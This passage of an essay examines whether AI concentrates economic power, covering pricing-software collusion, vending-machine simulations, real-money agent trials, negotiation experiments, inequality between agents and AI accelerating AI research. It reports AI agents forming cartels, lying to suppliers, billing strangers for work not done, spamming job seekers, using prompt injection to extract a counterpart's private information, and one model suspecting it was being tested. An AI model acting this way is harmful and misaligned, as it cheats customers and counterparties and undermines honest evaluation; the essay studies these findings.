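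If firms copy whichever rival earns the most, they will tend to copy the one that undercuts the others, and prices will fall. High prices are more likely to last if all sellers use similar software and none starts undercutting. Keppo and colleagues point to research by Assad and others on German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if all local competitors had adopted it.

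Tacit collusion weakens buyers, because going to another shop no longer gets them a better price, but it need not concentrate power among sellers. There are as many firms as before, and high prices may even keep a weak one in business. A dominant firm would emerge more easily from a price war that its rivals could not survive.

### AI in charge of a business

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The model starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of which cheat. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another, so they can openly agree to fix prices.

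Several models have colluded with competitors in business simulations. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one case, Fable 5 planned to supply a competitor with stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is closer to power than a high price is, because the competitor would have needed Fable 5's cooperation to stay in business. But other cartels were fragile. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

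Newer models don't all behave this way, even though their goal in the test is still to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games against other models. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5 when running a machine alone, $9,235 against $11,182, but its refusal to collude can't explain that gap because it had no rivals to collude with.

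Lying to suppliers can pay in a particular deal. Opus 5.5 told one supplier that it was already getting certain prices elsewhere, when it had asked for them and been turned down, and the new supplier matched them. Yet the highest earner, GPT-6 Astra, made $15,515 and never lied. GPT-6 Sol did lie and came second with $14,428. Good behaviour and profit are not consistently related across models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had earlier found that Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors but made less money.

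Another difficulty is that a model may realise it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Claude Fable 5.2 remembered details from a paper about the benchmark. It suspected that suppliers were fake and complaints were traps, and it finished twelfth. Such a model may cheat more than it would in an actual shop because it thinks nobody real will suffer, or less because it thinks its examiners are watching.

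Two trials with real money give little sign that ruthlessness makes money. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes one of them, in which seven models each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. After 72 hours, the seven models had no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs had voided the invoices.

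Andon Labs ran its own trial with stricter rules, including easy refunds and no unsolicited messages. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest loss, $89 per business, and made no sales. Both trials lasted only a few days, so they are weak evidence of what an AI would do once it had customers to exploit. But they suggest that people are harder to win over, or to cheat, than simulated suppliers.

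### When winning requires pleasing the other side

A negotiation competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested ruthlessness more directly. Entrants from around the world wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Entrants could test and improve their instructions in the preliminary rounds. The agents completed more than 180,000 negotiations in total, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

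*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), an earlier analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, explains why. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Another model scored those instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached more deals. They also earned more overall in the rental and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. But when agents did reach a deal, warm ones got less from it and dominant ones got more.

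Suppose £100 is at stake in each deal. A hard bargainer takes £80 but loses half its deals, so it earns £40 on average. A friendly one takes £55 but completes 90% of its deals, so it earns £49.50. Training an agent to win would favour the friendly one here, even if nobody cared about the other side's welfare.

A friendly AI agent can still be dishonest. One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, slipping instructions into the conversation to make the other AI reveal private information. The trained models in El and Zou's experiment also pleased their audience, sometimes by making up details. The other side, like a firm's customers, is protected only if it can tell a good deal from a bad one.

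The advantage of warmth also depends on the other side having an alternative. If the hard bargainer's counterpart could not realistically walk away, 90% of those deals might go through too, and the hard bargainer would earn £72. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organisers, accepts that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. The same firm might therefore do best with a friendly agent while it has many competitors and a ruthless one after they have gone. For example, a landlord needs an agent that tenants are willing to deal with if they have one flat among hundreds to let, but not if they own most of the flats in town.

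## Whether AI helps strong users more than weak ones

The first claim in step 3 of the argument is that AI strengthens whoever directs it, and the second is that it helps the strongest users most. Few people dispute the first, since people buy tools to increase what they can do. The second is harder to establish, because a tool that helps everyone can widen the strongest users' lead, narrow it or leave it unchanged.

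Suppose two law firms have resources of 10 and 5, and clients divide between them in proportion to those resources. The table shows what happens when both firms get a new tool.

| Effect of the tool | Richer firm | Poorer firm | Ratio | Gap | Richer firm's share of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 67% |
| Adds 5 to each | 15 | 10 | 1.5 | 5 | 60% |
| Doubles both | 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 67% |
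| Triples the richer, doubles the poorer | 30 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 75% |

A tool that adds 5 to each firm's resources is levelling, because the weaker firm gains proportionally more. A tool that doubles both firms' resources is neutral in that neither wins clients from the other, but the richer firm could now match everything its rival spends and have 10 left over, perhaps to buy a third firm. In the last row, the poorer firm has twice the resources it started with and still loses clients.

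AI could resemble any of these rows, depending on what makes its users unequal. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes users by whether they have AI agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. People also differ in how well they instruct an agent and how good they already are at the work it helps with.

### Better and worse agents

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how its model Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each of them in the office chat, without human involvement. The goods were real, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had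 a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead.

Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20. Together, the two estimates imply that an item would cost about $5 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, so part of its advantage may have come from finding trades that Haiku missed, which can benefit both sides.

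The volunteers barely noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be chance. The volunteers gave these answers after seeing the results of all four markets. Outside an experiment, someone who sold a bike for $38 would never find out about the $65. Tyler Cowen's argument that people will abandon AIs that serve them badly assumes that people can tell when they are being served badly.

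The evidence has limits. The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company and had only $100 each to spend. They carried out the deals from only one market, in which everyone had Opus, so nobody actually lost money to a better agent. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and they would overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus was better at finding good opportunities instead.

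*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models. Agents bargained over cars, electronics and property. The seller's agent knew what the item had cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, played both sides. Buyers paid 1% to 2% more when GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model replaced it as buyer, and sellers took in 7% to 14% less when one of those models replaced it as seller.

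Weak agents also made mistakes that had little to do with bargaining. The smallest Qwen model in the main test agreed to pay more than its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and the problem was worst when the budget was low. Agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their discounts were nearly 9 percentage points smaller than those of agents with the smallest budgets. A weak agent might therefore leave a poor user overdrawn, while a rich user would only pay more than necessary.

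*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports a third experiment, on wholesale supply contracts. The buyer and seller had to agree on a quantity as well as a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini bargained with each other and with copies of themselves.

| Buyer | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: GPT-5-mini |
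|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Like Opus, GPT-5.2 did better than the weaker model both as buyer and as seller. It kept almost two-thirds of the profit when it was selling. OpenAI's models tend to leave the seller with the larger share, whichever of them is buying, so GPT-5.2 got close to an even split as a buyer only by taking 10 points more from GPT-5-mini than another GPT-5-mini could. The most balanced deals, which came from a strong buyer facing a weak seller, therefore don't show that capable agents bargain more fairly.

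That pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. Someone who pays for a more capable agent may therefore get worse terms than a rival who chose a different supplier. Liang and Xu don't know what in the models' training accounts for the difference.

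The results of the three experiments look further apart than they are, partly because they use different units. Suppose a car costs a dealer £9,000 and would normally sell for £10,000. A buyer who pays 2% more loses £200, which is 20% of the £1,000 that the two sides are bargaining over. That is slightly more than the 17-point gap between the best and worst results for buyers in the table.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the seller's agent mattered much more than the buyer's, whereas in Project Deal the two mattered about equally. The information each side had probably explains much of the difference. A buyer who doesn't know what a car cost the dealer has little basis for negotiating, however capable its agent is, but a weak seller can give away a margin the buyer didn't know about. In Project Deal, items such as second-hand ping-pong balls had no list price, so both sides had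 to guess what they were worth.

Patience had a larger effect than the choice of model in Liang and Xu's markets. They told agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink as the talks went on. In the matches between OpenAI's two models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the buyer was in more of a hurry to about 67% when the seller was. Users can tell an agent to act patiently for free, whichever model they have. But a company about to run out of stock still loses money from the delay if the other side holds out, so savings may be worth more than a better agent.

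All three experiments gave each side one agent, so they did not test the advantage of running many. Liang and Xu mention that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which would be too expensive for its staff to negotiate one by one. A supplier with a single large customer has no use for thousands of agents. This is the clearest case of AI helping the stronger side more, even if both sides have the same model.

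### Skill at instructing an agent

Project Deal suggests that good instructions don't help a cheap agent beat an expensive one, so money may still matter. Some volunteers told Claude to negotiate hard, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. The hard bargainers' goods sold for roughly $6 more, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Their instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, on sale prices after accounting for the asking price, or on what buyers paid.

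Imas, Lee and Misra got nearly the opposite result in *Agentic Interactions* (2026). They asked people to write instructions for one agent to buy a used Toyota and another to sell it. Without a deal, the seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer would have to pay $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal and the same facts about the car, and people could test their instructions as often as they liked. A separate group of people bargained over the same car themselves.

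Outcomes varied at least as much when agents bargained as when people did. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that variance rose by 16.5% and that the share of deals splitting the $4,000 equally fell from about 35% to 14%. eLLMo uses the experiment to promote the simulated customers it sells, so it has an interest in making the result sound dramatic. But according to Bronevetsky (2026), who hosted a talk by Imas on the experiment, differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for 73% of the variation, and changing the model made little difference.

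The two experiments measured different things. Anthropic checked whether people had used an interview of less than ten minutes to ask for an aggressive style. Imas and colleagues had people write a complete strategy and practise with it, and paid them a bonus if it worked. Explaining to an agent when to concede and when to walk away may achieve much more than telling it to be tough. Anthropic's employees are also likely to be unusually good at instructing Claude, which would leave less variation to detect.

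Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to do what one wants "machine fluency", and they think it could become a new source of inequality. It doesn't necessarily favour people who were already good negotiators. In the experiment, women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but women's agents did better than men's, although the agents didn't know who had written their instructions. Measured traits, such as age, personality and negotiating experience, explained only about 17% of the variation in results.

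Large organisations can gain more from this skill than individuals can. A supermarket could pay an expert to write one set of instructions and use it with a million customers, each of whom would have to write their own. The advantage may not last, because developers could train agents to bargain well even with poor instructions. Bronevetsky's notes on the talk suggest that such training would narrow the spread in results between users. Results would then depend less on users' own skill and more on the developer's product.

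### Where AI narrows the gap

AI can also give an inexperienced user skills that used to take years to acquire. In *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiation, GPT-5 matched or outperformed business students who had spent a semester studying the subject. Adding software that structured how models reasoned about a negotiation improved weaker models a great deal and the best ones only a little. Someone who has never negotiated a salary could gain more from an AI negotiating agent than a professional who negotiates every week.

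Some of the benefit may reach people who don't use AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Groups whose players could let an AI take their turns captured about 62% of the possible gains, compared with 54% for groups without AI in an earlier study of the same game, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Roughly half the improvement went to players who had not used the AI, because it offered them better trades than people usually did. Players still preferred a version that only gave advice, though they earned less with it.

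Employers usually give everyone in a team the same software, so its effect on the gap between strong and weak workers depends on which group it helps more. The best-known evidence that AI can narrow this gap comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2023), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer-support workers at a software company. The company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats with customers. Workers with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and weaker workers resolved 34% more, while the output of the most experienced and skilled workers barely changed.

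Suppose a veteran resolves three problems an hour and a novice resolves two. If only the novice improves, by 34%, the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to about 1.1. The tool had learned from past conversations which replies tended to work, so its suggestions spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. The best workers had little to gain from advice based on what they already did.

A trial among small-business owners in Kenya found that AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 entrepreneurs an AI mentor, based on GPT-4, that they could consult over WhatsApp. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) reports no average effect on business results. But results improved by about 15% for owners who had been doing well before the trial and fell by about 8% for those who had been doing badly. With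 those changes, a strong business that had earned twice as much as a weak one would earn 2.5 times as much.

A support worker gets a suggested reply to a specific question, from a tool trained on thousands of similar chats, and soon sees whether it solved the problem. A shop owner who asks how to increase sales, by contrast, gets several plausible ideas and has to choose which of them suits the shop. In the messages, weaker owners tended to ask for help with harder problems. AI can help people who lack the knowledge a task needs by supplying it, but it can also make good judgement more valuable, which helps people who already have it.

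Results from later trials in large companies mostly resemble those from the support centre. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues (2025) combined experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Those with an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also helped employees who didn't usually develop products catch up with those who did.

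Weaker workers may catch up in output without learning anything. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. The support workers did better, staying more productive than before they had the tool even during outages, when it made no suggestions. A programmer who can do the job only with the employer's tool would find it harder to leave than one who has learned from it.

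These trials also mostly tested AI that assisted a person, whereas newer agents can complete whole tasks alone. If an agent did all the work, novices and veterans would produce the same results, but both would have little bargaining power. Differences would remain between the people who choose what agents do, and between organisations that can afford different numbers of agents.

### Workers or their employer

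When a novice catches up with a veteran, their employer may gain more power than either of them. In the support centre, workers with two months' experience and the AI tool performed as well as those with more than six months' experience and no tool. The company could therefore more quickly replace someone who left. In the example above, the company used to lose one solved problem an hour if it replaced the veteran with the novice. With the tool it loses about a third of one, so the veteran has less bargaining power when threatening to resign.

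The best workers also helped create the tool that weakened their position, since it learned from their conversations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe this process in their account of centralisation. Knowledge that a company used to lose when an experienced employee left now stays in a system the company controls. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers for the data used to train such tools.

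Novices could still benefit. A worker who solves 34% more problems is worth more to every employer that uses similar tools, and companies competing for staff might bid up the pay. David Autor's hope that AI will let more people do expert work relies on a similar argument. But if AI enables many more people to do the job, employers also have more applicants to choose from. Whether a novice gains bargaining power depends on which grows faster, the number of people who can do the work or the demand for it.

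Early evidence gives little sign that pay kept up with productivity. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay. Workers who used chatbots reported saving around 3% of their time, and only 3% to 7% of the resulting productivity gain reached them as higher earnings. The records ended in 2024, when AI could do much less and wages had had little time to adjust. Employers did not necessarily keep the rest of the gain, because some of it may have reached customers as lower prices or better service.

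AI that helps novices catch up with experienced workers does them no good if companies stop hiring them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, including customer support and software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had kept their positions. Other causes, such as a slump in technology hiring after the pandemic, may explain part of the fall. Still, a company that needs fewer people may prefer to keep its experienced workers and use AI for the work new hires used to do, even if AI would have helped the new hires most.

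The gain found in the Procter & Gamble trial could concentrate power or spread it. If one person with AI can do the work of two, a manager has one fewer colleague to persuade when making a decision. But an employee who no longer needs a colleague from another department may find it easier to leave and start a rival business. That is more realistic in consulting, where a new firm needs little more than clients and a computer, than in consumer goods, where it also needs factories and space on supermarket shelves. The Kenyan owners kept whatever they gained from AI because they already owned their businesses.

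AI can therefore narrow the gap between people while widening the gap between people and organisations. If a company's novices caught up with its veterans, economists studying wages within the company would find more equality, even if all the workers had less influence over how it ran. For the argument about power, it matters more whether workers can still refuse an order and whether the company would struggle without them.

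### Baseline agents and matched agents

Two proposals aim to protect people with weak agents. The first is a baseline service for everyone, which *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) credits to Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. The second, from other researchers, would give agents credentials so they could choose to deal only with agents of similar ability. Pattison and colleagues support wide use of personal agents, which they think could weaken online platforms' hold over their users, but they don't expect an easy solution to inequality between agents.

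A baseline agent would be most useful for preventing contracts that lose money for one side. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the cheapest group of models accepted such contracts in 19% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6%, and the best models in none when they bargained with copies of themselves. When the best models of different companies bargained with each other, they agreed to three such contracts in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Giving everyone an agent as good as the middle group would therefore prevent nearly all of these losses, and a simple program that checks each contract before signing might do the same for less money.

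The baseline would do less about unequal terms. Upgrading a buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by under 3 points when the seller already had GPT-5.2. The same upgrade for a seller facing a GPT-5.2 buyer raised the seller's share by about 14 points, so small traders might benefit more than shoppers. The baseline would also have to improve as the best agents did. The cost of keeping it up to date depends partly on how long cheap models stay behind expensive ones, which is part of the wider question of whether leads grow or shrink.

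Someone also has to provide the baseline agent. A shopping platform might offer one free and design it to favour the platform's own products. Project Deal suggests that customers might not notice. A publicly funded agent would avoid that conflict of interest but create another when citizens used it to challenge a government decision, such as a tax bill. Letting users choose among independent suppliers would help only if they could compare the deals each agent got.

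In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier suggests a different way to strengthen weak users. He imagines 10,000 residents whose agents join together as soon as a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and demand a single price for accepting the increase. Each resident alone has little to bargain with, and a better agent would not change that. Together they might be able to block the plan, if the law gives them a right to clean air that the factory has to buy. The same software could help large companies fix prices, so competition law would have to distinguish between the two uses.

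Matching agents by ability could work for two neighbours selling furniture to each other. But it needs a reliable measure of ability, and the contests between OpenAI, Google and Alibaba suggest that general capability poorly predicts who gets the better deal. Two equally good agents could also reach very unequal terms if one user gave better instructions or the other had to settle quickly. A credential certifying an agent's ability might even make matters worse by showing sellers which customers were easiest to overcharge.

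Matching the two sides' agents would be hardest to arrange where the sides are most unequal. A bank has little reason to use a weaker agent just because its customer has one, unless the law requires it or the customer can easily borrow elsewhere.

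## When a lead in AI grows and when it shrinks

A bank with a better agent than its customers has an advantage today, but the customers may have an equally good agent next year. Step 4 of the argument is that leads grow instead. Economists who study contests have a formula that shows when this would happen. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. If one side commits resources *x* and its rival commits *y*, the first side wins the share

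*x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ)

The exponent *m* measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in resources raises the share won. The share can be part of a prize, such as a third of the customers, or a one-in-three chance of winning all of it.

Suppose two AI companies start with 60% and 40% of the resources, and each company's winnings in one round are its resources in the next. The table shows the leader's share.

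| | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After round 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| After round 2 | 53% | 60% | 84% |
| After round 3 | 51% | 60% | 96% |

Each round raises the ratio between the two companies to the power *m*. The ratio starts at 1.5 to 1. With *m* = 2, it becomes 2.25, then about 5, then nearly 26, so the smaller company is almost eliminated after three rounds. With *m* = 1, the ratio stays the same, and with *m* = 0.5, the companies move towards equality. Much of the dispute about step 4 is therefore about whether AI pushes *m* above 1.

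A leader can pull away even if each extra pound it spends brings it less than the one before. With *m* = 2, a company has increasing returns, where each extra pound brings more than the last, only while it has less than about 58% of its rival's resources. A leader with 60% of the combined resources is well past that point, but its lead still grows because it wins 69% of the prize.

### Poorer rivals and outside money

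The example assumes that both companies commit all their resources to the contest, but in practice the poorer side often commits a larger share. Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that this is why poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position, and that the richer side gains ground only if decisiveness is high enough. Suppose the richer company commits 30 of its 60 units and keeps the rest for its other businesses, while the poorer one has no other business and commits 35 of its 40. Even with *m* = 2, the richer company wins only 42%.

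The poorer side may also get money from elsewhere. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give the example of xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Within 17 months its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a widely used leaderboard. xAI had no earlier earnings from selling AI, but its founder could pay for computing power. As long as investors will back challengers, the side that leads in one round won't necessarily have the most resources in the next.

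A different formula in Hirshleifer's 1989 paper gives a less comforting result. It depends on the gap between the two sides' resources rather than their ratio:

1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *y*)))

Here *k* represents decisiveness. The choice of formula matters for AI because a general-purpose tool may multiply what everyone can do. Suppose two law firms have resources of 10 and 5, and a tool doubles both. Under the ratio formula, each firm's share stays the same. Under the gap formula, with *k* = 0.1, the richer firm's share rises from 62% to 73% because its lead grows from 5 units to 10.

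Hirshleifer thinks the gap formula suits contests in which the loser has somewhere to retreat, information is poor, or the winner gets tired. In such contests, a side that commits nothing can still keep something. In one of his examples, the prize is worth four times as much to one side as to the other, and the side that values it less gives up without a fight and keeps about 7%. Many markets resemble this. A small law firm, for example, can keep clients who have known its partners for years. AI could therefore widen a large firm's lead without driving the small one out of business.

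### Scale, data and ownership

Korinek and Vipra describe several reasons why a lead in building AI models might be a large advantage. A developer has to pay for training before it sells anything, but serving each additional customer is cheap. If a model costs £1 billion to build, that comes to £10 per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and £100 per customer for one with 10 million. The larger developer can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model. It can also sell the same model to hospitals, law firms and programmers instead of building a new one for each industry.

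Training costs have also risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for the most advanced systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Suppose developers together earn £12 billion a year after running costs, and each must spend £1 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support 12 developers. If that cost triples every year while revenue doubles, the market can support eight developers after one year and five after two. If revenue also triples, it can still support all 12. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether costs or revenue will grow faster.

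They expect other advantages to matter less. They don't think conversations with users are the main source of better models, though these can help train the next model, which attracts more users. They also cite Joshua Gans, who shows that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind, provided that extra data soon becomes less useful. The first million conversations may teach a model far more than the hundredth million. Chatbot users also gain little when their friends join, unlike users of a social network. Habit probably helps the leader more, since people tend to stay with a product they know. Recruitment probably does too, because researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, and newcomers have to pay extra to attract them.

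Some companies own several layers of the industry. Google designs chips, trains models on them and builds the models into Gmail and Google Docs. An independent developer may have to rent computing power from a company that sells a competing model. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was also developing its own models, which gave it considerable leverage over OpenAI. Combining the layers can also benefit customers, because separate owners might each add a profit margin.

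In their first draft, in September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a single model, GPT-4, as having a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. Scale, data and users' habits hadn't protected OpenAI's technical lead for even two years, although it still had many more users. Korinek and Vipra still warn against taking much comfort from this, because many online platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors took most of the market.

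### AI that speeds up its owner's research

AI can help build its own successor, an advantage that online platforms never had. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better AI than its rivals makes faster progress on the next version, which speeds up the version after that. The loop continues only if progress doesn't become too difficult. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The next two models take 9 months and about 7 months. If each model is also a third harder to develop than the last, the two effects cancel out and every model takes 12 months.

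There is now good evidence that part of this loop exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied research at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers examined data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the researchers tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

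Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's figures to estimate the contribution of AI alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they put it at 1.7 times the historical pace. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied a chance of under 4% that a speed-up that large would occur by November. They now expect that by some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They wrote quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, and one of their simpler extrapolations gives mid-2028. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic said in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated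 progress. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

A developer can speed up without extending its lead, because its rivals may speed up too. Suppose the leader works at 1.7 times the old pace. In a year it makes as much progress as it once made in about 20 months. If the follower still works at the old pace, the gap widens by more than 8 months' worth of progress. If the follower works at 1.5 times the old pace, the gap widens by only about 2. If both work at 1.7 times the old pace, the gap in ability stays the same, but a follower that would once have needed six months to reach the leader's present position would need three and a half.

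How much followers speed up depends largely on which AI they can use. They can buy access to a leader's released models, but not to the unreleased ones that 80,000 Hours worries about. It also depends on whether they can learn the leader's methods. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could copy some of what makes it fast.

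Lifland and colleagues think that if, in the near future, a company trains an AI that can replace its best researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. A research lead big enough to dominate the industry would be worth stealing, so it might not last as long as the research alone would suggest. Ordinary competitors would still be behind, since few of them have a state's intelligence services.

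### Information and large pools of capital

AI may also strengthen large organisations that don't develop it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from an old problem with selling information. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Researchers, journalists and others who produce information can earn money from it only if something slows its spread or use, such as copyright, patents or the difficulty of working out what new information is good for.

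AI could remove much of the difficulty of finding and using published knowledge. Suppose a university chemist publishes a way to make batteries last longer. In the past, one small firm might have noticed the paper, seen its value and had several years to build a business before others did the same. If AI can read every new paper and explain its commercial uses, all battery makers learn about it in the same week. The firm that already has a factory then gains the most. For this reason, Vincent and colleagues expect the value of most recorded information to flow to large pools of financial or political capital. They also think any two of these pools would be stronger together than apart, so they see no natural limit to this concentration. They call the extreme case, in which one or very few actors hold nearly everything, a "capital singularity".

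The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Small firms often survive by knowing something their larger rivals don't, and AI could well take away that advantage. But if five companies have battery factories, all five can use the chemist's idea, and competition between them may pass most of its value to battery buyers. Mergers have limits too, because managers of a very large company struggle to know what is happening inside it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's account of centralisation suggests that AI might loosen this limit, but nobody has shown that AI would remove it. The 2025 paper presents an argument but no measurements of its own.

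Vincent and colleagues point out that free access to AI models might not solve the problem, because the best models may stay ahead of the free ones and because it takes capital to profit from either. They would rather let producers of information bargain as a group over how AI companies use that information, much as a trade union bargains over pay. Antitrust law might treat such a group as a cartel, so they want governments to clarify when one would be legal.

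Like the chemist, AI companies produce information that others can copy. Other developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so obtain some of its abilities without paying for the original research. The ease of copying that weakens small producers of information could therefore also weaken the leading AI developers.

### How followers catch up

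Diminishing returns can shrink a lead even if no developer copies another. Suppose a model's score rises by 100 points every time its developer doubles its total investment. A developer that has invested £400 million is 200 points ahead of one that has invested £100 million. If each invests another £400 million, their totals are £800 million and £500 million, and the gap falls to 68 points. But if the leader keeps its total at four times the follower's, the gap stays at 200 points however much they both spend.

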